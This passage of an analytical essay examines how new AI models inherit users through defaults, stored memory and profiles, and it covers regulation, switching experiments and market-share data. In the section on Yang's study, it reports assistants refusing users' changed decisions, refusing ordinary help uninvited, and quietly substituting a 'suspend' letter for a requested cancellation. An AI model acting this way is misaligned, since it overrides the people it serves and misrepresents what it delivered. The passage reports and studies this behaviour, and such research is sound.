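Siri differs because Apple controls the button that opens it but can buy the model elsewhere. Srinivasan mentions that Apple built ChatGPT into Siri. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's response to a British consultation (KGI, 2026) cites a news report that Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini for a revamped Siri. Apple has reportedly put private hooks into iOS 27 and macOS 27 that would let apps run Siri on an outside model such as Claude, according to Engadget's *UK competition watchdog wants to give Android and Chrome users more search* (2026). Apple said in June 2026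 that it would withhold the new Siri features from users in the European Union for now because it couldn't reach an agreement with regulators, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026).

A successor model normally inherits only its own developer's channels, but Siri's arrangement removes that limit. If Apple changes supplier, the new supplier's model inherits people who have talked to Siri for years and may never have had an account with that supplier. The arrangement also lets Apple remove a model that its developer would prefer to keep in service. Google and Microsoft control both the button that opens the assistant and the choice of model, so no other company can limit their access to users in this way.

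### Being shown an assistant is not the same as relying on it

Making an assistant the default ensures that people see it. Someone who searches for a train time may find an AI-written answer above the links without having asked for one. She uses the assistant if she asks it a follow-up question, and she relies on it if she plans her trip around the time it gave. Figures on placement don't measure how many people use the assistant or rely on it.

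Reliance is hard to measure in search, because a person can rely on an answer just by reading it and closing the page. Srinivasan cites studies in which greater use of Google's AI Overviews was associated with fewer clicks on the links below. Some readers presumably trusted the summary enough to stop there, but others may have found it useless and given up, so fewer clicks are only indirect evidence of reliance.

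An assistant built into office software may be on every screen in a firm even though hardly anyone opens it. The executives in the four-country survey, for example, used AI little themselves, although most of their firms had adopted it.

### How strong defaults are

The best evidence comes from search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group, where nothing changed, or to one of three treatments.

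| Treatment | What participants did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Named the search engine they wanted as their default and got help setting it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Could earn a payment, usually $10, for using Bing for 14 days, and then chose freely | 58% switched for $10, and a third of those stayed with Bing |
| Default change | Could earn $10 for making Bing the default for two days, with no instructions afterwards | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

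Asking people to choose a search engine changed almost nothing, because most Google users already thought they preferred Google. Some changed their minds after using Bing. Of those who chose to stay with Bing after using it for 14 days, 66% said it was better than they had expected. Allcott and colleagues conclude that being the default helps Google mainly by keeping people from trying the alternative.

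Inattention had a separate effect. Among people in the default-change group who still used Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all the data and estimated that 34% of users were persistently inattentive and that the effort of switching was negligible.

The inattention result is more important for whether a new model will inherit an assistant's influence. These people knew they had changed search engines, and Bing looked different from Google every time they searched. People have less to notice when a new model is put behind the same button, so at least as many would probably carry on as before.

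The experiment also tested what happens when the service gets worse. For some of the Google users offered $10 to try Bing, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so the least relevant came first. Those users rated the results lower, but Bing's market share did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The estimated drop was 3.4 percentage points, though the data are consistent with a drop as large as 9. The payment also gave participants a reason to put up with bad results for two weeks. Still, the finding counts somewhat against the sceptics' expectation that users leave when a service deteriorates, since people may notice the decline and stay.

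Allcott and colleagues did not study phones or assistants. They warn that switching could be harder on phones and that their participants were richer and better educated than American adults overall. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) describe a 15-condition experiment meant to fill part of this gap. It changes the default search engine on people's iPhones as well as their computers. In one condition, participants choose from a list that excludes Google, and a follow-up phase checks whether changes last.

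Findings about search engines may also not apply to assistants. In the model of Allcott and colleagues, the median user of Google's browser Chrome would accept $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, which suggests that many people barely care which search engine they use. They may care more about an assistant that has a year of notes on them. ChatGPT's growth is also evidence against the power of defaults, because people went out of their way to use it even though its developer doesn't own a major phone or desktop operating system. A default probably matters most to people with no strong preference, and to everyone for small requests that don't seem worth opening another app for.

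Santesteban, an economist, argues that defaults will matter more as search engines give answers instead of links. He reasons that the default service will get the most conversations, learn from how people respond, and improve faster than its rivals. Allcott and colleagues found little sign of this effect in ordinary search. They estimated that if Bing had Google's data, the share of its results that people click would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their work speculative. Companies may learn more from conversations than from clicks, so the effect could be larger for assistants.

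### American limits on exclusive deals

The American case began with search and later expanded to include AI. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. Google maintained its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements, according to Judge Amit Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* on the final judgment. Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December.

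Google can no longer sign or keep exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to the Department of Justice, which brought the case. It also can't require a phone maker to preload Gemini as a condition of licensing another Google app. According to the court's summary, reprinted by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*, Google can't forbid its partners to carry a rival's generative AI product at the same time.

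Google can still pay to be the default, but the payments must not depend on exclusivity and the agreements may last no longer than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. These payments came to more than $26 billion a year, according to PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*. The one-year limit covers Google's AI app as well as its search engine, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) notes that it gives AI companies in particular a regular chance to compete for the default position. Santesteban doubts this will be enough, since Google can outbid them each time. The remedies last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

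These limits make it easier for Google to lose a default position, but the companies still choose the default. If a phone maker signs with another developer when the year is up, that developer's model could gain every user who never changed the setting.

### Equal access to Android in Europe

The European Commission instead addressed what an assistant can do once someone has installed it. On 16 July 2026 it adopted a binding decision under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. Google must give rival assistants the same access to 11 Android features that its own services have, free of charge. It can't limit this access to the phone's default assistant.

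The features cover four things:

- starting an assistant, with the home button or a wake word
- context, which includes app data stored on the phone and live input from the screen, camera and microphone
- acting in other apps and changing the phone's settings
- the phone's own resources, such as AI models that run on the device and permission to work in the background

With *screen automation*, an assistant opens apps in a separate virtual window and operates them as a person would. In the Commission's example, it reads a shopping list and orders each item from the supermarket's app while the user does something else. Google currently reserves this feature for its own services.

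Google must make most of the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Android 19 must let users call several assistants on one phone, each with its own wake word, by 1 August 2028. A separate decision requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, and providers of AI chatbots with search functions can apply for it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

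TechSpot reports that Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, said the decisions risked undermining "vital privacy and security safeguards". The Commission partly allowed for such concerns by letting Google restrict five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, to apps that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Independent bodies as well as Google will certify these apps. Google must publish the final terms and begin accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

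Commentators disagree about how much effect the rules will have. A working paper from the think tank Bruegel, *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), called the April draft substantive and well targeted. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, which compares the draft with the final decision, finds that the Commission gave some control back to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Phone makers can also still choose which apps to preinstall and make the default, and charge for the position. The decision therefore helps people who look for another assistant much more than those who don't.

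### Britain's proposed choice screens

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wants Google to ask people to choose a search service. In October 2025, it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose specific rules on the company. The CMA made its first proposal in January 2026 and published a revised one on 23 September (CMA, 2026). The revised proposal would let AI assistants appear among the options if they meet technical and security criteria.

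Under the UK plan, users setting up a new Android phone or Chrome would see a search choice screen that includes AI assistants, and they couldn't skip it. They could then try a rival for at least a week before committing, and would get a prompt each year that they could skip. If more than 12 services qualified, five would get a place by popularity and seven at random, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026).

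The CMA published responses on 26 October, and EconoTimes describes three of them. Google argued that assistants fall outside the activity for which the CMA designated it, and that assistants could push rival search engines off the list. OpenAI wanted assistants included but objected that Google would decide which competitors qualify. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, objected to measuring popularity by app downloads, because people download AI apps for many purposes besides search. It added that its selection rate among French users had tripled once it reached the top five.

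As of 6 November the CMA was still analysing the responses, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026), and had said it expected to decide by the end of the year. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features inside Google Search, but not the separate Gemini assistant. If the rule takes effect in this form, someone could choose ChatGPT for the search box and still get Gemini from the home button. At a CMA meeting, a publisher similarly asked how well choice screens would work as assistants move from the browser to the device, according to the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*.

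Past choice screens have done little. KGI, which favours stronger rules, writes that most studies found the screens alone failed to change European markets. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes the British plan, also describes their effects as modest and short-lived. Allcott and colleagues predict that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share of American desktop search by only 1.3 percentage points.

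The week-long trial is more promising, because people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment changed their minds after using Bing. The researchers suggest going further by making a smaller rival the default at first and showing a choice screen later. They estimate that this would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off. Making Bing the permanent default everywhere would shift far more people, but it would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, since many would be using a search engine they like less.

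A company can also withdraw a choice it offers voluntarily. In July 2026, Switzerland's competition authority was looking into Google's removal of the search engine choice from Android phones there, according to AFP's *Swiss probe Google dropping search choice on Android phones* (2026).

### What easier switching does to inheritance

All of these measures apply to Google, so they don't limit Microsoft's control over Copilot in Windows and Word. They also concern which company's assistant people get, which doesn't change when a company replaces its model. People would see the CMA's yearly prompt about their search provider regardless of which models that provider had used since the previous prompt.

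Proponents of the inheritance argument can say that defaults let the platform keep its access to users and pass it to any later model it chooses. Sceptics can answer that easier switching reduces the influence any one successor inherits. If Android users spread out over several assistants, a dangerous new Gemini would reach fewer of them, and the rest would already have a working alternative when people discovered the problem. Someone who has used two assistants may also notice sooner when one starts giving odd advice.

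But the access rules could also increase the risk if people add assistants instead of replacing the one they have. Suppose 100 million phones each have one assistant with deep access, and any new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If all the phones use the same assistant, there is a 1% chance that all 100 million are exposed at once. If the phones are split equally among four assistants whose risks are independent, the expected number of exposed phones is still 1 million, but the chance that all are exposed at once falls to one in 100 million. If every phone instead has all four assistants, each with deep access, the chance that a given phone is exposed to at least one dangerous model rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

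The European decision makes both outcomes possible. It lets people leave Gemini, and from 2028 they will also be able to call different assistants for different tasks on the same phone. Users must consent before an assistant gets access to a feature, so they can limit how many assistants have access. But they consent to an assistant, and its developer may later change the model it runs on.

Certification could have the same weakness. The Commission describes a process for certifying apps, but a developer can replace the model behind an app without changing the app itself. Unless the final terms require a new assessment when the model changes, the new model could gain the right to operate someone's screen because the app passed with an earlier one.

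## Stored memory and user profiles

When a developer replaces the model behind a certified assistant, the new model inherits the right to operate the user's phone, along with any notes the assistant has kept about the user.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it keeps nothing from a conversation after the conversation ends. Its only information about a user is what the software puts in the *prompt*, the text it receives before each reply. To give an assistant persistent memory, developers save text outside the model and put the useful parts into later prompts.

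Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025), in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents*, describe an experimental assistant with four stores:

1. The most recent messages, word for word.
2. Summaries of a longer stretch of conversation, which a language model writes every few exchanges.
3. Long-term notes. After each exchange, a model writes down what seems worth keeping, adds tags and a time, and links the note to the five most closely related ones.
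4. A user profile, which starts as a form with empty fields for things like name, age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone. A model fills in the fields from what the user says, without asking.

The long-term store soon holds far more than any one answer needs, so the software has to choose. It turns the user's question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the embedding of each note. A common measure of how close two embeddings are is

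similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

where q is the embedding of the question and m that of the note. A value near 1 means that the two texts are about much the same thing. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose the delivery coordinator asks about the late supplier and her question becomes (0.9, 0.1). A note that this supplier tends to deliver late, at (0.8, 0.2), scores 0.99. A note that she signs with her first name, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.22. The software puts the first note in the prompt and leaves out the second.

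Commercial assistants combine these methods in different ways. According to *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), some summarise past conversations, some pick out people and relationships, and some retrieve old exchanges relevant to the current question. Increasingly, they also build a profile of the user's inferred interests, goals and beliefs.

All this except the embeddings is ordinary text, like the delivery coordinator's notes, and a successor can read it from its first day. If the developer also changes the program that makes the embeddings, it has to compute new embeddings, which it can do from the saved text.

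The successor may even get more out of the records than its predecessor did. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. A more capable model could also reread years of chats and infer things the old model did not. Yang, Iqbal and colleagues give some idea of how much a reader can infer from users' prompts. After software had removed names and other identifying details, a profiler could still assign an average of 1.93 labels per prompt from a list of interests that advertisers use.

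Stored memory is an exception to the sceptics' point that an inheritance is worth less to a more capable system, because such a system can learn more from the same archive. A very capable model might also learn as much from a week of new conversations, but the user would first have to spend that week talking to it.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

The companies' help pages from 2026 describe three different arrangements. The main pages are OpenAI's, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

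| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can use | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region | Notes on individual topics and, on paid plans, a search of past chats | Preferences and facts, plus data from Google services such as Gmail and Maps if the user connects them |
| What the user can inspect | A summary, and the sources behind some answers, though either may leave things out | Every topic it has saved, with the option to edit it | Imported chats, which carry an icon in the chat list |
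| How to delete something | Delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copy | Delete the topic, because deleting the chat doesn't remove it | Delete single imported chats or a whole import |
| How to move it | Download the chat history, or ask ChatGPT what it remembers | Paste in a list from a rival, or ask Claude for a verbatim copy | Paste in a list from a rival, or upload a full chat history |

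ChatGPT's saved memories include details the user explicitly asked it to keep, such as a name or a diet. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* contrasts these with what ChatGPT picks up from past chats. If someone once said they liked Thai food, ChatGPT might suggest it when they ask about lunch.

In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but does not delete its source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. It may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out, so a user's records can affect a successor through training as well as through the prompt.

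Claude's defaults are narrower in that it doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it. It never saves certain facts, including criminal history and immigration status. If the owner of a company account turns memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organisation.

An assistant can lose part of its stored memory when its developer changes how it keeps notes, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic recently made such a change to Claude, which used to update a summary of the user's conversations every 24 hours and now saves separate topics during a chat. When Anthropic moved people to the new system, it warned them that Claude might seem to have forgotten something and let them export the old memory until 9 September 2026.

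Many users can't supervise these notes because they misunderstand how they work. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their early twenties. Some thought an assistant remembered things only within one conversation, while others thought their chats went straight into the model's training data. One participant who worked in AI research had never used the memory function. The sample is small and the products have changed since. Still, someone who believes that an assistant forgets everything when a new chat begins has no reason to look for old notes before a new model reads them.

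### Better answers and harder exits

People accept all this because memory makes an assistant more useful. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much more useful, using data that 15 people downloaded about themselves from several companies. An AI agent running on Claude models tried to pick out each person's next Amazon purchases from a list that also contained 40 other products. Using only Amazon data, it put at least one real purchase in its top five in 86.6% of 351 tests. With a year of Google and YouTube activity added, the figure was 90.0%.

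The gain was larger when the agent recommended videos. Participants said they would want to watch 53.3% of its suggestions when it knew only their YouTube history, and 61.6% when it also had their Google, Amazon and Twitter data. For suggestions outside their usual viewing, the figure rose from 45.3% to 58.3%. The group was very small, and Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary. Still, the same improvement would help a seller find products that a particular person can't resist.

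Memory also makes an assistant harder to leave. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, argues that an assistant becomes more valuable the more deeply it knows one person, and that switching then feels like a "cognitive amputation". Brcic does not measure this effect but suggests ways to do so, such as timing how long a new assistant takes to perform as well as the old one.

AI companies have since tried to make switching easier for their rivals' customers. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises an import in under a minute, after which the first conversation "feels like your hundredth". Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the method. The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant requesting a list of every memory it has and everything it has learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the answer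 into Claude.

That promise is marketing, and Anthropic calls the feature experimental. Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The list also depends on how well the old assistant reproduces what it has stored, and it can't include conclusions that the assistant never saved and would draw again from the chat history. The coordinator could move her notes about the supplier this way, but she would have to reconnect her mail and calendar.

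### Whether knowing someone makes persuasion easier

Notes about a person could also help a system change her mind, by letting it choose arguments she finds convincing. Experiments have produced mixed results. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans wasn't statistically significant.

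Larger experiments found little or no benefit from personalisation. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages changed opinions, but tailoring them to the reader had no statistically detectable benefit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, found that personalisation added less than a percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered far more, increasing its persuasive effect by up to 51%.

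The larger studies deserve more weight, so a successor probably wouldn't need a profile to be persuasive and wouldn't gain much from a short one. But these experiments gave the models only a few facts or the answers to a questionnaire, so it is unknown how much a model would gain from a year of someone's private conversations, which might reveal when the person is tired, what they are ashamed of and whose approval they want.

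### When an assistant holds people to their past

A system can also use what it knows about someone without trying to change her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a user changes course and the assistant gives its picture of her more weight than her latest instruction. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in" when the user hasn't authorised the assistant to intervene.

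Refusing a request because the user set that limit earlier is different from imposing a limit nobody asked for. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When he later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. In another report, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day, called the requests procrastination and declined to help, although nobody had asked it to police the user's time.

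Yang then tested six models. Each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In two versions, the executive mostly stood by that decision, and in the third he came to regret it. The executive then reversed course and asked for a letter that carried out the new decision, such as an offer to bring Alex back.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, usually because it first asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Kimi K2.6 delivered it in 26 runs, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44 each, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 letters and announcements.

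About 36% of the delivered letters contained changes the executive had not requested, such as an apology to Alex. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 announced that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 contained an email saying only that the plan to go public was paused or postponed.

To test how such behaviour affects people, Yang recruited 360 adults in the United States for a role-play about a $10,000 investment in a startup. They first worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors. After the lead investor withdrew money, every participant chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's response depended on the group to which Yang had randomly assigned each participant.

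| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled | Preferred suspension to cancellation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's own top reason for investing | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing anything specific | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
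| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

The assistant's open resistance stopped many people from acting, but everyone who did send a letter sent the one they had asked for. When the assistant substituted a different letter, nearly as many people completed the task as when it obeyed, but 75% of the group sent a letter that did something other than what they had asked. The group rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the obedient one. Eleven of the 45 people who sent the substituted letter still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

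The groups whose decision the assistant reopened also allow a small test of personalised persuasion. The share who sent a letter was 8.2 percentage points lower when the assistant quoted people's own reasons back to them than when it made a general challenge. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 25-point drop to a 9.3-point rise, so the experiment can't show whether the quotation helped.

The stakes in Yang's experiment were imaginary, and 43% of people changed their minds even when the assistant did what they asked. Yang scripted all the assistant's replies, and participants couldn't edit the letter themselves. They could ask for changes, but if they complained about tone or wording, they got a tidier letter with the same substitution. In real use, someone who reads "suspend" where she asked for "cancel" can correct it herself, but a delivery coordinator who reads only the first line of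 a draft might miss it.

The model comparison is more informative about inheritance. When asked for an opinion, the models gave one based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 runs, including all 45 with GPT-5.5. They had all formed a view of the case, but only some acted on it without being asked. How a successor uses inherited notes will therefore depend heavily on its own training. Notes that one model used to help the user could become the next model's grounds for overruling the user, or the reverse.

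Yang's models had taken part in the conversations they later defended, and the study didn't test memory that lasts across sessions. A successor would be reading notes about the user's relationship with another model, and might treat them with more detachment. Researchers could test this by switching models after the tenth round, just before the request for the letter.

### Whether companies or users should hold the profile

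Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that a company gains power over people simply by remembering their shared past better than they do. Friends forget each other's awkward moments, which makes it easier to forgive and change, but an assistant's records last until someone deletes them.

In their account, this gives the company four advantages. It can bring up past episodes when doing so suits its purpose. It can present its logs as the true story in a dispute, for example when a customer contests a refused loan. People come to depend on its records to run their lives. It also learns more about their fears and temptations over time. The imbalance exists even if the company is kind and never exploits it. Oberman similarly argues that a kind advisor's conduct gives no protection against a later advisor.

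Dorri and Zwick's argument is conceptual, and they offer propositions for others to test. It applies less to today's assistants than to a bank's hidden records, because users can reread their own chats and, in Claude, open every saved topic. The imbalance remains where users can't see everything, as with ChatGPT's incomplete summary.

Wang and colleagues start from the opposite observation, that no single company knows enough about a user. Amazon sees what someone buys but not why, and Netflix won't share its data with a competitor. Only the user can combine this data, and AI agents can now help users make sense of exported files that few people could previously read. Wang and colleagues therefore want users to hold their own profiles and decide what to do with them.

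Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if people follow their proposal and feed everything into one cloud assistant, its provider could know more about them than any company does now. They reply that models which run on people's own devices are improving quickly, and that special hardware could stop a cloud provider from reading or keeping the data. Both replies are predictions about what people will use. Their own experiment ran on a cloud company's models, though participants first removed or disguised sensitive details.

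On the present evidence, Dorri and Zwick describe the existing arrangement more accurately, while the arrangement Wang and colleagues describe is preferable but few people have it. A profile stored on the user's own computer would at least make inheritance her decision, because a new model would have no information about her until she gave it access. This advantage would shrink if she gave the assistant standing access and never reconsidered it.

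### What portability does to inheritance

As Wang and colleagues explain, Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain their personal data in a machine-readable format and transfer it to another company. Since September 2025, the Data Act has extended similar rights to data from connected devices. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from combining personal data across their main services without consent, and the European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for getting around that rule.

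Article 20 applies to data that a person has "provided", so it may not cover what an assistant has inferred about them. The law also doesn't require competitors to offer a convenient way to import the data. As of April 2026, Google didn't offer Gemini's import tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

Dorri and Zwick want portability because it makes it easier for customers to leave a company, and Brcic wants governments to require it. If a successor behaves badly, people who switch lose less because they can take their notes with them. But portability also removes a limit on which models can inherit a profile. A new OpenAI model would normally receive only what people had told ChatGPT, whereas a portable profile can go to any company's model, including one its owner has never tried. Dorri and Zwick also want to keep memories about health, money and entertainment apart,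 but an export that lists everything in one block puts them together. Separate memory for each project, which ChatGPT and Claude both offer, is closer to what they want.

The new assistant also reads a description of the user that the old one wrote. If the old assistant misjudged the user or exaggerated one of her habits, the new one starts with the same mistake and has no conversations of its own to check it against. Users can correct the description before they paste it in, and they rarely get such a good view of how an assistant has described them.

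Moving a profile to another assistant copies it. Pasting ChatGPT's memories into Claude doesn't delete them from ChatGPT, and Google may use imported chats to train its own models. If a user switches twice without deleting anything, three companies have her profile, and each can give its copy to every model it later releases.

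## Whether users stay when products and models change

Users can change assistants, although stored memory makes this harder. Someone who has switched twice may have a profile with each of three companies. If many people switched like this, a new model might start without much of its predecessor's audience.

*Churn*, the rate at which customers leave, can be measured at four levels. The delivery coordinator's provider can replace the model, as it did overnight. Her firm can cancel the assistant and buy a different product. The maker of a product can keep the interface but buy the model from another developer. Or she can stop using assistants and write her own emails again. Unless she stops, a newer model will replace the old one in her work.

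### The best model changes every few weeks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then through June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

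Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these changes may be ties. It also counts changes between models from the same company. Its record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2025 were o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and in two of those four changes one OpenAI model replaced another. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023, a somewhat longer period than the one in which Epoch counts 17 changes between models.

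Most people don't switch models whenever a new one takes the lead. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default 451 days later, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In between, at least six other models led Epoch's index, two of them from other companies. Someone who wanted the best model throughout would have had to keep switching, but ChatGPT gave its users GPT-4o by default. Frequent changes in the leading model are therefore weak evidence that influence is fragile. They may even lead new models to inherit influence more often, because a developer that has fallen behind has a reason to release a new model to its existing users.

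### ChatGPT's share has fallen while its use has grown

The best data on products come from companies that sell data. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* gives Similarweb's estimates of website visits up to spring 2026.

| Assistant | Share of the app market, January 2025 to early 2026 (Apptopia) | Share of web traffic over twelve months (Similarweb) |
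|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1% to 45.3% | 77.6% to 53.7% |
| Gemini | 14.7% to 25.2% | 7.3% to 26.7% |
| Grok | 1.6% to 15.2% | Flat at about 3% |

The two companies agree about ChatGPT and Gemini but not about Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, so the result depends on whether one counts apps or websites. Shares can also change quickly. Claude's share of web traffic rose from 1.4% to nearly 8% over the same twelve months. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Claude gained 2.9 percentage points in one month, reaching 8.9% by 26 May 2026.

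A service can lose share without losing users. Generative AI sites averaged 9.5 billion visits a month between June 2025 and May 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*. If total visits grew by the same 70% while ChatGPT's share fell from 77.6% to 53.7%, ChatGPT's own visits rose by about 18%. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* also describes steady growth in visits to ChatGPT. The exception among the four services it compares is Perplexity, an AI search service whose website visits have mostly declined since October 2025.

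Similarweb also ranks the four apps by *stickiness*, the share of monthly users who open the app on a given day. ChatGPT comes first, and Claude is slightly ahead of Gemini. Similarweb calls this retention, but it measures how often people use an app, not how long they stay. If the same 500 people open an app every day and another 500 open it once a month, its stickiness is about 50%. It would still be about 50% if all 1,000 left and 1,000 people with the same habits replaced them. Measuring retention would require following the same people for months. Similarweb sells a service for tracking brands across several assistants, so it benefits from the impression that the market is fragmenting.

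The general habit of using assistants is growing. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the AI policy team at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, estimates that use across OECD countries rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. The average visit grew from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 minutes in early 2026. The OECD does not sell an assistant, but its estimates rely on Similarweb, which combines a panel of millions of internet users with data from websites and public sources. The estimates exclude people who only use apps and count anyone who visits once in a month as a user.

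The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* describes a young cohort as opting out, which would mean they are giving up the habit of using assistants. The OECD figures show that people under 35 make up a smaller share of users than two years ago, but the total has grown so much that the number of young users has almost certainly risen. A small group could still be giving up assistants without showing up in these totals.

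Many people use more than one assistant. The OECD team found that people who visit chatbots other than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost always visit at least one of those three as well. EMARKETER reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google, so people who took up ChatGPT have mostly kept using Google.

### Firms add suppliers more often than they replace them

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper on managing several AI providers at once, reports that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Most of these changes were therefore upgrades, which carry a provider's existing position over to its newer model.

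Spending shifted much more. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The paper explains the difference by noting that firms add new suppliers while keeping the old ones. Its figures come from other publications and appear to originate with Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and benefits if Anthropic looks successful. That interest matters more for the spending shares than for the low rate of switching, which helps every established supplier.

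Software developers who can change models easily do so quickly. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the academic economist Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where one program can call models from many companies. New models gained most of their users within weeks. Some drew users from competing models, while others mainly brought in new demand, and apps commonly used several models at once. Fradkin calls the work preliminary. People who choose a marketplace built for switching will switch more than a typical firm, so his results suggest what happens when changing models takes little effort.

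### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

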